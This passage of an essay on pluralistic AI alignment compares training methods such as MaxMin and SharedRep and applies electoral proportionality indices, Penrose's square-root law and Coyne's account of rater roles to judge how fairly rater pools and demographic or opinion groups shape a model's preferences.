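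They tested both methods on writing film reviews and solving school mathematics problems. In the film test, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted positive ones, preferably short. In the mathematics test, both groups cared about correct answers, but the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted detailed explanations. The table shows the minority's average satisfaction. A MaxMin policy trained with the groups' true preferences scored 0.808 on films and 0.415 on mathematics.

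| Minority's share of data | Films, MaxMin | Films, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped at every minority size in the film test and up to 10% in the mathematics test. At 15 and 20%, plain MaxMin did better on mathematics, plausibly because a group with enough data of its own gains less from sharing. But SharedRep's mathematics score was lower at 20% than at 1%, and MaxMin's was lower at 5% than at 1%, although more data from the minority should help. Variation between training runs may explain part of this, so the exact point at which MaxMin overtakes SharedRep is uncertain.

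### How an index scores these methods

*MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin as equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum of the groups' scores, where the weights are whatever makes that sum as low as possible, which makes it easier to compare with group weighting. The weights shift towards groups with low scores, regardless of population share. Kim and colleagues' rule, by contrast, ties each group's share of the output to its estimated size.

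Suppose 90% of people want one answer and 10% want another. Each side scores 1 for its own answer and 0 for the other, and there is no KL penalty. MaxMin gives each answer half the time, since any other split would leave one side with an average score below 0.5.

| Result | Majority's answer | Loosemore–Hanby | Sainte-Laguë | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 90% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
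| Majority takes all | 100% | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| MaxMin | 50% | 40 | 178 | 0.56 |

MaxMin scores far worse on both indices than the majority-takes-all model, which ignores the minority completely. The indices are correct as measures of proportionality, because MaxMin gives the minority five times its share. MaxMin scores better only on the smallest ratio, which is now the majority's. A developer who chooses MaxMin to protect the minority should therefore report each group's satisfaction alongside the index, or readers may mistake that protection for a recruitment error.

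Identifying the worst-off group is also harder than it looks from the formula. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in C's reward model would fit C's comparisons equally well. But it could make C look like the best-off group, and MaxMin would then optimize for another group. Subtracting the starting model's average score under each group's reward model from that group's scores removes this ambiguity. The method then protects the group that has gained least from training, which may not be the group that the finished model serves worst.

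## When proportional influence is the right standard

The Loosemore–Hanby index measures only the distance from proportionality, so a score of 40 can't show that a developer who trains with MaxMin was wrong to put the worst-off group ahead of population shares. Renwick, who separated unfairness to voters from effects on government, could assume that votes entitle a party to seats. But whether a group's size entitles it to influence over a model depends on what the raters are there to do.

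### What the raters are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some question, or hold authority over the model as a kind of "mini-legislature".

OpenAI described the raters for InstructGPT as an extension of its researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled hard cases. The ideal rater in this role judges as the researchers would, so it made sense to screen candidates for agreement with them, and a high index is not a fault. Coyne thinks the role suits matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because a company has some right to decide how its product talks. A high index becomes a problem if the company also tells people that the model reflects their values. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that responsibility for harm may then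 appear to pass from the designers to raters who never had control.

If raters supply evidence about facts, a good pool may be extremely disproportional. Coyne gives the example of checking whether a model has given the right dosage of a medicine. About one American in a thousand is a pharmacist, so a pool of only pharmacists would score 99.9 on Loosemore–Hanby when grouped by profession, but it would check the dosage far better than a representative pool. Coyne adds that people outside a group often can't anticipate how an answer might harm its members. Gathering evidence about harm therefore takes a wide range of raters, and the number of raters from each group matters more than the group's share.

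The right standard is harder to choose when an answer may offend a minority. Suppose group C is 10% of the population, and 80% of its members would find an answer offensive, compared with 10% of everyone else. In a proportional pool of 100 raters, 8 of the 10 from C and 9 of the other 90 would object. Since that is only 17% of the pool, a majority vote would label the answer inoffensive. If the developer wants to know whether the answer offends members of C, that label is wrong, and only ten of the raters provide relevant evidence. A pool drawn entirely from C would give the right label, even though it would score 90 against the whole population. If the developer wants to know whether the answer breaks the wider community's standards, the proportional pool is the right one, and Coyne recommends training on the percentage who object rather than on a yes-or-no label.

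The case for proportional influence is strongest when raters have authority to decide contested moral and political questions, where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter. Nobody elected the raters, so in Coyne's account their claim to decide rests on their being a random or representative selection of the population and on the designers' agreement to be bound by their decisions. A high index undermines that claim, but a low one isn't enough to establish it, because a company could pick a perfectly balanced panel and then overrule it.

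A legislature with proportional seats still passes laws by majority vote. Similarly, for raters with authority, an index applies most naturally to pool shares and data shares, and a group that loses one question outright has not necessarily been treated unjustly. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when there are many votes and the losers on one can win another. A group that loses on nearly every contested prompt has a much stronger complaint, and only outcome shares can show those losses.

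Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different kinds of judgement, and the indices should be calculated separately for each kind too. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 10,000 comparisons concern political controversies, and group A supplies 900 of them. If A also supplies 5,100 of the other 9,000, it supplies 60% of the whole dataset, which matches its share of the population. With B and C merged, the index is 0 overall but 30 for the political comparisons, where proportional influence matters most.

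Whether the case for proportional influence rests on authority or on evidence about public opinion, it depends on raters having opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had given identical answers clearly different scores. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had formed one on the spot in another 32%. One rater gave the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" a score of 87 one time and 54 another. These percentages apply only to cases already known to be inconsistent, not to ratings in general. Even so, a group could supply its full share of the data without the data reflecting much of its opinion.

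### Which population

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the preferences everyone shares shrink to almost nothing as more people are included, which is its objection to the common view that a model should follow the values of humanity. It distinguishes people directly involved with AI systems, including developers, regulators and users, from the larger group whom the systems affect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions the narrower option of choosing the raters most directly exposed to a possible harm.

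A company's choice of target population can matter more than anything it does in recruitment. In this invented example, a company from country X has one pool of raters and two possible target populations.

| | Pool share | Share of users | Share of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 60% | 55% | 15% |
| Country Y | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Country Z | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| **Loosemore–Hanby** | | **5** | **45** |
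| **Sainte-Laguë** | | **1.3** | **162** |
| **Smallest ratio** | | **0.83** | **0.30** |

The company's rater pool is nearly proportional to its users, but people in Z have less than a third of the share they would have if the pool were proportional to everyone affected. Both calculations are correct, so a company that picks its target population after seeing the results can usually find one that makes its pool look good.

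Users are the easiest population for a company to count, but the model partly determines who they are. In the running example, group C makes up 10% of the users and 5% of the raters, a ratio of 0.50. If half of C's users leave because the model serves them badly, and everyone else stays, C falls to 5.3% of the users. Its ratio rises to 0.95 even though the company has recruited no new raters. A developer who wants to represent users should therefore at least set the target population before training and include people who tried the product and gave up.

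Electoral systems also have to choose which population to count. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, mention that in *Evenwel v. Abbott* the US Supreme Court discussed registered voters and eligible voters as alternatives to total population when dividing up seats. All three are official counts, but nobody keeps a register of the people a chatbot affects, who might include a job applicant whose letter an employer's model reads.

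In practice, recruitment often determines how much influence each group has. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive prompts. About a third lived in the US, which has about 4% of the world's population, so the US share of participants was roughly 8 times its share of the world's population. All participants also had to read English. OpenAI acknowledges the small sample and the selection bias. Its staff then adopted some of the changes the rankings suggested and postponed or rejected others, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence but did not hold authority.

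### Do demographic groups stand in for views?

Most indices calculated so far group raters by traits such as nationality, age or religion. If members of different groups want the same things from a model, a skewed rater pool may still be unfair but will hardly change the result.

One recent study seems to suggest that different groups of raters make similar choices. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, wrote 2,262 short requests for advice, each with two possible actions. One action expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and the other went against it. Ten people from a pool of 550 mostly American or British raters judged each request. Groups chose the action that expressed the trait at similar rates. For empathy, the rate was 42% among both American and English raters, 41% among women and 43% among men. The largest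 gap between sizeable groups was 6 points, also for empathy, between raters aged 18 to 34 (47%) and those aged 45 to 54 (41%).

These rates are averages over hundreds of different scenarios, so they can hide large disagreements. Suppose young raters choose the empathetic action 80% of the time in family disputes and 20% of the time in workplace scenarios, and older raters do the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of scenario, both groups have a support rate of 50%, even though they disagree sharply on every scenario. The study had only ten raters per scenario, too few to compare groups on individual scenarios. It shows that no large group leans consistently towards or away from these four traits, but not that the groups agree about what a chatbot should say.

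*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) provides evidence for the opposite view. In the study, 23,404 people in the US and UK chatted with two anonymous models at once, on any topic, and picked the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

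This study measures preferences between chatbots directly, but it doesn't have everyone ask the same questions. Young and old people may have asked about different things, and the Mistral model may be better at what the young asked about. Many of the lower-ranked models were also statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score could move a model several places. All three authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and benefits commercially if demographic samples matter. These problems don't rule out a real age difference, but the rank shifts probably overstate how far tastes differ.

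Research on labelling tasks is also divided. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites one study that found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education, and another, covering eight datasets, in which such traits explained only a limited part of the variation. Their usefulness seems to depend on the task. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), demographic traits, especially age, helped to predict ratings of toxic comments but did little to predict ratings of a chatbot's safety. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes that some studies reporting a benefit from demographic data did not test whether knowing who made each rating would have helped as much.

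Much of this conflict disappears once we distinguish group averages from individual preferences. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer an answer, and the groups are equally large. Knowing a person's group lets us guess their preference correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and group membership explains only 4% of the variance in preferences. But if the first group makes up 70% of the raters, support in the pool rises from 50% to 54%, and a small β could turn that shift into a much larger gap in the model's answers. So demographic groups can be poor predictors of individual views and still be worth balancing. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns against the reverse inference, from a group's average to its members, which statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

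### Groups defined by opinion

The alternative is to group people by what they want, as Kim and colleagues do by putting everyone with the same favourite answer together. Such groups cut across demographic ones. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that, in each country, substantial numbers leaned towards every combination of traditional or secular values with survival or self-expression values. Each person's position on a dimension was based on only about seven choices, so some of the spread is noise. Even so, a pool with the right number of Italians could easily misrepresent the mix of values among Italians.

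When there are two opposing answers, the Loosemore–Hanby index for opinion groups is the difference between an answer's support in the pool and in the population. Developers care about this error when they use raters as evidence of public opinion. The demographic index gives only an upper limit on it, and only if the raters are typical of their groups. People who sign up for online rating work may well be untypical, in which case the pool's opinions could differ from the population's even if the demographic index is 0.

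Opinion groups also have drawbacks. They change from prompt to prompt, so finding their population shares requires a separate survey on each question, whereas one census figure for the share of women works for every question. They also miss the unfairness of excluding people whose opinions are already represented. Suppose group A is 60% of the population, and 55% of both the group and the population prefer an answer. A typical pool made up entirely of A's members then scores 0 by opinion and 40 by group. The pool is fine as a poll on that one question, but it is indefensible as a small legislature because 40% of the population could never have served on it. A developer should therefore use opinion groups to check evidence, and add demographic groups when raters hold authority.

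### Extra weight for small groups

Some legislatures deliberately give small groups more than their proportional share of seats. According to the European Parliament, Germany has 96 of its 720 seats for 2024 to 2029, and Malta, Luxembourg and Cyprus have 6 each. Relative to population, Malta has about nine times as many seats as Germany. Under this principle, called degressive proportionality, a larger country gets more seats in total but fewer per inhabitant.

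A second precedent comes from the statistician Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 considered how countries should vote in the new United Nations. Suppose each country holds a yes-or-no vote and sends one delegate to vote for the winning side. If $n$ citizens vote independently, each equally likely to choose either side, the chance that one citizen's vote breaks a tie is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

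In a country four times as large, a citizen is therefore half as likely to decide the national vote. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) explains that the larger country's delegate needs twice the power of the smaller one's, rather than four times, to give all citizens equal influence on the final result. This is Penrose's square-root law. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) approximates it by setting each country's voting weight in proportion to the square root of its population. Applied to groups A, B and C, the formula gives weights of 47, 33 and 19%. A developer that intended these weights and achieved them exactly would still have a Loosemore–Hanby index of 12.7.

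The square-root law is a poor guide for raters, however. It compensates for groups voting as blocs, whereas each rater's comparison enters the training loss separately. The law would become relevant if a developer trained one reward model per group and let the reward models vote. Even then, as Kurz and colleagues point out, it fails if members of a group tend to think alike, and shared leanings are usually the reason for tracking a group of raters. In Kurz and colleagues' model, where people choose from a range of options and share some of their group's leanings, a group's voting power should be proportional to its population.

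A better argument for extra weight is that a low KL strength shrinks a small group's share of the answers. For example, a group might make up 10% of the population and want one of two possible answers to a prompt while everyone else wants the other. If the starting model favors neither answer, the group needs 32% of the data to get 10% of the output when the KL strength β is 1/3, and 45% when β is 0.1.

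But the correction fails when the groups divide differently. Suppose C has 32% of the data and A and B divide the rest in proportion to their sizes. On a prompt where B agrees with C, the two groups have 55% of the data and, at β = 1/3, their preference prevails 65% of the time, though they make up only 40% of the population. Changing the training rule is a better remedy than permanently giving one group extra data.

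One can also argue for a minimum number of raters from each group, because ten people from C can't show how opinion divides within C, whatever their total weight. A developer can recruit extra raters from C and then scale down their comparisons, so that C has plenty of raters but only its proportional share of the data. Petrova and colleagues did something similar, recruiting about equally from 22 demographic categories and then weighting the results to match the census. If the running example's pool had 45 raters from A, 25 from B and 30 from C, weighting would reduce the effective number of raters from 100 to about 84, a modest loss for three times as many raters from C.

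Giving C more than its share after weighting is harder to justify, because each member of A then counts for less. The European Parliament faces the same tension and commissioned *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024), which seeks to reconcile degressive proportionality with electoral equality. The Parliament has a fixed list of member states, but an analyst chooses how to divide raters into groups, and under square-root weights, splitting a group into four equal parts doubles its combined weight relative to everyone else. Kurz and colleagues note a related problem with Penrose's assumptions. If all voters were interchangeable, nobody could object to redrawing constituencies to make them the same size. A bonus for small groups therefore needs a reason tied to the particular group, such as a history of exclusion or greater exposure to harm.

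### Models that learn individual preferences

Perhaps a model shouldn't combine people's preferences at all. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on pooled comparisons serves an average user who may not exist, and that models should instead learn what each person wants.

The argument is strong for matters of taste. Suppose 60% of users want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats. A model that is always direct suits 60% of users. A proportional model, which is direct 60% of the time whoever is asking, suits a user only 52% of the time on average ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). It treats the minority better, but it gives more users an answer they don't want. A model that learned each user's taste could satisfy nearly everyone, and the groups' shares of influence would then hardly matter.

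Personalisation could also capture the conditions people attach to their wishes, which a choice between two answers can't record. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people often attach such conditions, wanting some behaviour "if requested" but not "by default".

The main objection to personalisation is that regulators and the public can't easily audit a model that behaves differently for everyone. Gârbacea replies that personalisation can have limits. Tone, length and technical level can vary freely, but value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and protection from harm to third parties must stay the same for all users. Somebody still has to set those limits. OpenAI accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, but it wants public input on the defaults and on how far users may change them. Defaults matter most to new users, about whom the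 model knows nothing, and to people who never change the settings.

It isn't obvious that a default should be proportional either. When people were evenly divided on a piece of advice, Taubenfeld and colleagues found that a typical model still recommended the same action more than 90% of the time, and models from different companies mostly agreed with one another. The researchers don't propose that an assistant draw its advice at random from public opinion, since users value consistency. But one assistant that always takes the same side pushes millions of people the same way. The experiment told the models to commit to one action, so it didn't test explaining both options, which may be the best default on a divided question.

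Limits on what a model will do are different, because they often protect people other than the user. If a model helps one person write a humiliating message about another, the target can't change the model's settings to prevent it. Everyone affected should have a say over such limits, and personalisation makes their share of influence more important, because limits are among the few things people still decide together. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to report what they have ruled out, who made the rule, and whether the rule suppresses some populations' views more than others'. A developer could answer the last question by calculating the advantage ratios separately for the prompts a limit blocks and for the rest.
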